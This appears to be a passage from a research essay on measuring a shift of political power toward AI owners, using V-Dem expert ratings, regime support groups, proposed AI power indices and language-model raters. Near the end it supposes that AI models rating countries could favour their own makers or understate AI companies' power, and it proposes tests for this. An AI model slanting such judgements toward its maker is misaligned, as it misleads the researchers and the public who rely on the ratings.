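If experts already rate a country 0, they can't report that AI has made the wealthy's monopoly on political power harder to break. For example, an oligarch who buys an AI system to track striking workers may destroy the last effective form of opposition while the ratings stay the same.

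The published 0 to 4 version would also understate a further fall, as it understates any change near the ends of the scale. With the thresholds from the earlier example, a one-unit fall on the latent scale lowers the score by 0.31 for a country that starts at −2 and by 0.95 for one that starts at 0.5.

If AI owners push aside the landowning families who used to run a country, but ordinary people have no more say than before, the right answer is 0 in both years. The wealth indicator is therefore most likely to show a gain by AI owners in countries where ordinary people still have a fair amount of influence to lose. The United States was close to the average in Cole's data for 1981 to 2011, so its score had room to fall.

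### The advantage of broad wording

Despite these gaps, V-Dem's general wording lets experts count influence whatever technology produced it. They choose from the same five answers for landowners in 1900 and for the owners of television stations a century later, and V-Dem never needed to add a question about railways or radio. A question about AI and power written in 2012, when V-Dem began recruiting experts, would probably have missed companies that sell general-purpose models to ministries.

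The six signs of power are equally general. An AI system that chooses which tax returns to audit affects how officials implement decisions, and one that selects the news can affect the political agenda. If rich people use such systems to get their way, an expert can lower the rating without understanding how the systems work. Narrower measures can miss influence gained in ways their designers didn't foresee.

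This is a good defence of the wealth indicator in cases like Halvia's, where AI owners gain at ordinary people's expense. It helps much less with Torrin's three merchants, a president with state-run AI, or an overseas supplier. Those cases are difficult because of who gains and who loses, and they would be just as difficult if the power came from railways instead of AI.

Broad wording also makes a fall in the score harder to explain. If Halvia's score falls in a year when both the AI company and the mining families win fights in parliament, users can't tell from the score which of them gained power or whether AI contributed.

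## Other measures and changes that could reveal a shift sooner

V-Dem already collects some data that might show power gained through AI sooner than the wealth indicator does. In its regime survey, experts identify which groups a regime depends on to stay in power, and "business elites" is one of the options. Outside V-Dem, researchers have begun to design measures specifically for AI, but none yet provides a yearly score for every country.

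### The groups a regime depends on

A regime here means the formal or informal rules that determine who governs. Coppedge and colleagues define a support group as one that backs the regime and whose withdrawal would substantially raise its chance of losing power. Experts select every group that fits from a list of fourteen, including the military, the state bureaucracy, large landowners, urban workers and business elites. They also choose the group whose withdrawal would most endanger the regime. Further questions cover the total size of the support groups, and which groups want to remove the regime and might be able to.

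V-Dem combines most of these answers more simply than it combines the ratings on the wealth question. For each group on the list, it publishes the share of experts who ticked it. In an example from *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025), three of five experts consider the urban working class an opposition group, so its score is 0.6. For the most important support group, V-Dem takes the most common answer and settles ties in favour of the group that more experts ticked. It uses the statistical model only for the size of the groups.

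Suppose a general rules Ostrel, and the police come to rely on one AI company to track the general's opponents. The company's owners are loyal and have asked for nothing in return. An expert has little reason to change the wealth rating, because the owners haven't influenced any decision. But the regime question is about what would happen if they withdrew their support. Knutsen and colleagues count resources that a group could mobilise if needed, as well as those it already uses, so an expert could tick business elites as soon as the police can't manage without the company. This is the best reason to expect the share of experts who tick business elites to move before the wealth score.

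The share also responds more to individual experts. If one expert in five ticks a new box, it rises from 0 to 0.2 at once, with no starting estimate to hold it back. Knutsen and colleagues point out that a middling share may reflect middling influence, because experts differ in how important a group must be before they tick it. If $x$ is the group's influence and $\theta_r$ is the level at which expert $r$ ticks the box, the share among $n$ experts is

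$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} \mathbf{1}[x \ge \theta_r]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. As the owners' influence grows, the experts with the lowest thresholds tick the box first and the share climbs in steps. The answer on the most important group would change much later, when business elites overtake the military.

A measure that responds to a single expert's answer can also change because that expert made a mistake. Suppose nobody has ticked business elites in a hundred countries, and each of the five experts in each country has a 5 percent chance of ticking it wrongly this year. The share would then rise in about 23 of the hundred countries through error alone. Waiting until at least two experts in the same country tick the box would cut this to about two countries.

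Experts leaving the panel can also create false changes in this measure. Knutsen and colleagues treat a group as part of the support coalition once the share of experts selecting it reaches 0.5. If two of five experts have selected business elites and one of the other three leaves, the share rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and business elites are counted in the coalition, even though nothing has changed in the country.

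### Where the regime questions fall short

The Ostrel example works because Ostrel is an autocracy. In a democracy, experts have to consider who keeps the democratic system going rather than who supports the current government. If an AI company in Halvia gets parliament to drop a tax on data centres, democracy there doesn't then depend on the company. The regime questions are therefore weakest in countries like the United States, where the wealth indicator has the most room to fall.

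The group categories are also broad. Knutsen and colleagues warn that a regime could lose the support of most of the ethnic groups behind it while the entry for "ethnic or racial group(s)" stayed the same. Similarly, when three of Torrin's merchants take over from the other 197, experts would select business elites both before and after. The question on size wouldn't show the change either, because its lowest answer covers everything up to about 1 percent of the population, which is far more than 200 people in most countries.

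A company that supports neither the regime nor its opponents may not appear in either list, even if the government depends on it heavily. The survey has a separate variable for the most powerful group in the country, but it uses the same fourteen categories. The only foreign actor among them is "a foreign government or colonial power", so no category covers an overseas AI supplier.

Knutsen and colleagues found that support groups varied much more between regimes than within them. This is reassuring about the quality of the data, since a new regime usually brings new supporters. But it's another reason for caution about using the data for early warning, because power may move towards AI controllers without a change of regime.

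V-Dem also didn't update the regime survey for version 15, so the support-group data in the March 2025 release stopped at 2023. Coppedge and colleagues list the survey as active again for version 16. The survey would be useful as a warning only if V-Dem kept running it every year.

### A proposed index of power over AI

In 2025, researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index that would measure the power of organisations over one another instead of the power of rich and poor. It starts with four groups: technology companies, governments, academia and civil society, which includes the general public. The researchers expect to divide these groups further, since start-ups and giant companies have little in common.

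The index would describe each pair of actors separately in each direction. For the power of actor A over actor B, it would record

- A's bases, meaning resources such as money, data and computing power;
- the means by which A uses them, such as passing a law or funding research;
- the scope, or which of B's actions A can affect;
- the degree, or how much A changes the probability of each action;
- the cost to A of exerting influence;
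- the cost to B of complying or refusing.

Most of this comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 analysis of power. The degree can be written as

$$M = \Pr(\text{B does } s \mid \text{A acts}) - \Pr(\text{B does } s \mid \text{A does not act})$$

If a minister has a 20 percent chance of dropping a bill and an AI company's objection raises it to 70 percent, the degree is 0.5. The definition is clear, but nobody can observe what the minister would have done without the objection, so estimating the degree would require much the same judgement as V-Dem's wealth question.

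Four groups have twelve one-way relationships between them, and six entries for each relationship make 72 entries. Dividing the technology sector into ten companies raises the total to 936. The designers haven't settled on a formula for combining these entries, and they warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. For example, averaging could wrongly treat a company with enormous computing power but few ways to use it politically as equivalent to one with moderate amounts of both.

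The index has no data yet. Its designers have developed the theory, which is only the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building such indices. For the remaining steps, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again until their views settle. V-Dem, by contrast, keeps its experts apart. But the Delphi experts would choose what to measure, and discussion is probably more useful for that than for rating a country.

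If someone builds it, the index could cover several cases that the wealth question leaves out, such as a government's growing power over AI companies, or a company's power over a government even if its directors aren't rich. Some of the bases, such as computing power, could be updated quickly from public records. But the index would probably compare groups of actors rather than countries, so it might not show whether power had shifted in Halvia or Torrin. A frequently updated figure for computing power would also measure resources, so it would have the same weakness as using wealth to measure political influence.

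### A dashboard and a pilot index

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* addresses the concern about gradual disempowerment by gathering metrics and news on how far AI systems are taking over human roles in work, creativity, companionship, government and decision-making. This information is relevant if every group of Halvians loses influence to AI systems in the same proportion, a change the wealth indicator can't record.

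Measures of this kind reflect use more directly than power. If AI drafts four fifths of a ministry's letters, officials may still decide what every letter says, or they may sign whatever they get. The share of letters doesn't show which is happening, or whether any influence is held by the AI systems or by the people who own or direct them.

To catch a shift even earlier, a pilot index from 2026 measures how exposed a country is to democratic decline made worse by AI. Its designers argue that waiting for damage to appear is risky because the damage may be harder to reverse than in the past. They scored 27 countries on economic inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, state capacity and polarisation. Scores range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, with higher scores meaning less exposure.

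The pilot has 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 on the general health of democracy. Its launch description doesn't name the datasets behind the 88, so it's unclear whether they include V-Dem's wealth indicator or any other V-Dem data. If they do include the wealth indicator, a fall in both that indicator and the pilot's results would partly be the same evidence counted twice, and that part of the pilot couldn't be updated until V-Dem's release each March.

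The results also depend on how the five parts are combined. The designers use the ordinary average, which lets a strong part make up for a weak one. A country with four scores of 90 and one of 40 averages 80, ahead of a country that scores 78 on everything. The geometric mean penalises imbalance and gives the first country 76.5, which puts it behind the second. Switching to the geometric mean moves New Zealand from 10th place to 19th.

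An exposure score could help researchers decide where to look for a shift of power, but even a perfect score wouldn't detect the shift itself, because a country can be exposed for decades without one happening. V-Dem could, for example, recruit a few extra experts for the most exposed countries so that it could detect smaller changes there.

### New questions for the experts

V-Dem could also change its own surveys. The new questions and vignettes described here are meant to fill gaps in the existing ones and don't come from a published proposal.

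A question that separates the very richest from the merely wealthy would cover the case of Torrin's three merchants, but it would be hard to word. Suppose it were about the richest ten-thousandth of adults. That group would be roughly 26,000 people in the United States, a sensible number for studying large campaign donors, but only 200 in a country with two million adults. If Torrin is that size, all the merchants would fall into the top group, and the question would not reveal the takeover.

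It would probably work better to leave out the cutoff and ask whether a handful of people can get their way when most other wealthy people oppose them. That question would come closer to testing power, and experts could answer it from actual disputes. It would still miss people who control AI without being rich, such as the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board.

A question on companies, including foreign ones, could cover that gap. V-Dem could build on its existing question about whose approval the head of government customarily seeks before making important decisions on domestic policy (Coppedge and colleagues). The answers include the military, a religious body, a foreign power and "other". Experts who choose "other" can type in a name, such as an AI company, but V-Dem releases these written answers only on request and after review. If V-Dem added "a domestic company" and "a foreign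 company" to the list, it could publish the share of experts who chose each.

This would be a modest change, and it would cover the overseas supplier that makes a government drop a privacy law. But it would catch only fairly open influence. It would miss a minister who quietly avoids any bill the supplier might dislike, because that minister is not strictly seeking the supplier's approval.

New questions have no past scores for comparison. V-Dem could ask experts to rate earlier years, but the experts would know what happened later. This is a good reason to add such questions soon, while most experts can still describe the distribution of power before any large shift.

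### Vignettes about AI controllers

V-Dem could test how experts interpret the existing wealth question by giving them vignettes about hypothetical countries where AI matters to politics. In one, a company might draft most of the government's laws without ever having slanted them. In another, the people who direct the company might earn ordinary salaries. If experts disagreed widely about these countries but agreed about similar ones with landowners in place of the company, V-Dem would know that its instructions needed a sentence on AI.

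It could also test whether experts take influence less seriously when it comes from software. Half of them could read about a banking family that gets its way on taxes, and the other half about an AI company with exactly the same victories. With a standard deviation of 0.9 between experts, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent level requires about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.9^2}{\delta^2}$$

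experts in each half. For a difference of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 4, this comes to about 320. Around 900 people answer the wealth question, if the panels are of average size. V-Dem could therefore run the test if most of them took part, but not if only a randomly chosen fifth saw the vignette, as is usual.

### More frequent ratings

Quarterly ratings would shorten the wait between an event and the scores. If V-Dem needed two months to process each quarter, a change in early January would appear in about five months instead of fourteen. Coppedge and colleagues list a V-Dem online dashboard that tracked governments' responses to Covid-19 and their possible effects on democracy. The dashboard is a precedent for a special-purpose tracker, not a proposal to rate the distribution of power by wealth every quarter.

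Surveying experts every quarter would help less than it seems. Experts could look up a new emergency law in an afternoon, but it may take them a year to work out who now gets audited in Torrin. A slow shift would also be harder to see in each quarter, since a fall of 0.1 a year is only 0.025 a quarter. V-Dem's experts sometimes give up halfway through a yearly survey, and if the extra work made more of them leave, changes in the panel would create more false shifts. A quarterly survey of two or three questions in the few countries that are home to the leading AI companies seems more realistic.

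### Publishing growing disagreement

V-Dem could get an earlier signal from data it already has. When experts notice a shift at different times, they disagree more before the score clearly moves. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the experts lower their view of a country by $d$, and which experts do so is unrelated to where they started. The average falls by $qd$, and the variance between experts rises by

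$$q(1-q)\,d^2$$

The table shows this for a one-point drop when the starting standard deviation is 0.84, which is within the range Little and Meng found typical.

| Share of experts who notice | Fall in the average | Standard deviation between experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.84 |

Disagreement rises when the first experts change their ratings and falls again as the last ones follow. But the rise is small, and on a panel of five a single new member could easily move disagreement from 0.84 to 0.93. Comparing each expert's ratings with their own previous ones, and publishing how many experts lowered or raised them, would be more informative. If Pask and one colleague lower their wealth ratings and nobody raises one, that is worth knowing even if the score barely changes.

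This count would be especially useful across many countries. Suppose 2 percent of about 900 experts, or 18 people, lower their wealth rating in a normal year. If 45 did so one year, chance would be very unlikely to explain the increase, even if no country had more than one of them. A worldwide change in the experts' mood could also explain it, so V-Dem would need to check whether their ratings on unrelated questions had fallen too.

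Anyone could calculate this now from the file of individual ratings that V-Dem publishes, which also includes estimates of the experts' reliability. V-Dem would need to add a short yearly list of the countries where experts' ratings have started to diverge or move in the same direction.

### Language models as raters

Language models could rate every country every week at very little cost. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1. They gave the models the exact wording of 53 V-Dem questions and asked them to rate 171 countries for 2023. They spent less than €150 and estimate that human experts would have cost tens of thousands of euros.

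Within each country, the correlation between a model's 53 ratings and V-Dem's scores averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama-3.1. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 points lower than the experts' on average, and lower overall in about 80 percent of countries. Llama-3.1's were 0.5 points higher on average, and higher overall in 97 percent. Both models' ratings were close to the experts' in countries where the experts agreed with one another and differed most where the experts disagreed.

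Averaging the two models reduced the difference to about 0.1, close to the expected $(-0.28 + 0.5)/2 = 0.11$. Weidmann and colleagues stress that averaging works only if the models lean in opposite directions, which users can't know without first checking them against experts. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well agree more closely.

These correlations reveal little about the wealth question because they measure how well a model distinguishes a country's strong features from its weak ones among the 53, not how well it ranks countries on any one feature. Weidmann and colleagues expected the distribution of power by socioeconomic position to be difficult for models, because the texts they learn from rarely discuss it directly. In the two countries examined closely, El Salvador and Niger, the models did no worse on such questions than on easily observed ones, but two countries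 are weak evidence.

The models may also have memorized V-Dem's older scores. Weidmann and colleagues used data released after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have copied the 2023 scores. But most scores hardly change from year to year, so a model that had learned the 2022 scores could still match most of the 2023 scores. Averaging the two models still helped when the study looked separately at cases that had changed since 2022. The study didn't test whether either model could detect a change before the experts did, which is the important test for early warning.

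Language models do better at coding when they are given texts to read. In *Populism Meets AI* (2025), models given political leaders' speeches and an adapted version of the training material for human coders matched expert coders at rating how populist the speeches were. V-Dem doesn't give its experts a set of texts like this. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose using models to supply one. For each country, year and question, a model would compile background information with references, which the experts could then verify.

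Using the models to summarize evidence for the experts seems better than using them to replace the experts. It would leave a record of the evidence behind a rating, which V-Dem doesn't currently have, and Pask might learn about a tariff meeting that she had missed. But all five experts would start from the same summary. If it left out the merchants' lawyer, their errors would become more alike, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right. V-Dem could reduce this risk by showing experts the summary only after they had given a first rating, and recording both ratings.

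Using AI companies' models to help rate AI companies' power also creates a conflict of interest. V-Dem's impartiality rule also covers people with a financial reason to please powerful actors, so an OpenAI employee would be a poor choice to rate the political influence of wealthy Americans, especially as OpenAI's president is a major donor to an AI campaign group. OpenAI also decides how to train its models, which could bias them in its favour even if the company didn't intend it. Weidmann and colleagues didn't test whether models favour their makers, so this remains an open question.

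Using models from several companies would remove only part of the problem. Suppose every model underestimates the power of AI companies in general by $g$, and each also underestimates its own maker's power by $o$. If $k$ companies' models rate a country where one of those companies dominates, their average error is

$$g + \frac{o}{k}$$

Averaging ratings from five companies' models shrinks an own-maker bias of 0.5 to 0.1, but the general bias stays the same however many models are used. Researchers could measure the own-maker bias by giving a model two descriptions of the same invented country, one with the model's maker as the dominant company and the other with a rival. To measure the general bias, they could replace the AI company with a bank or mining firm and compare the models' ratings with those of human experts.
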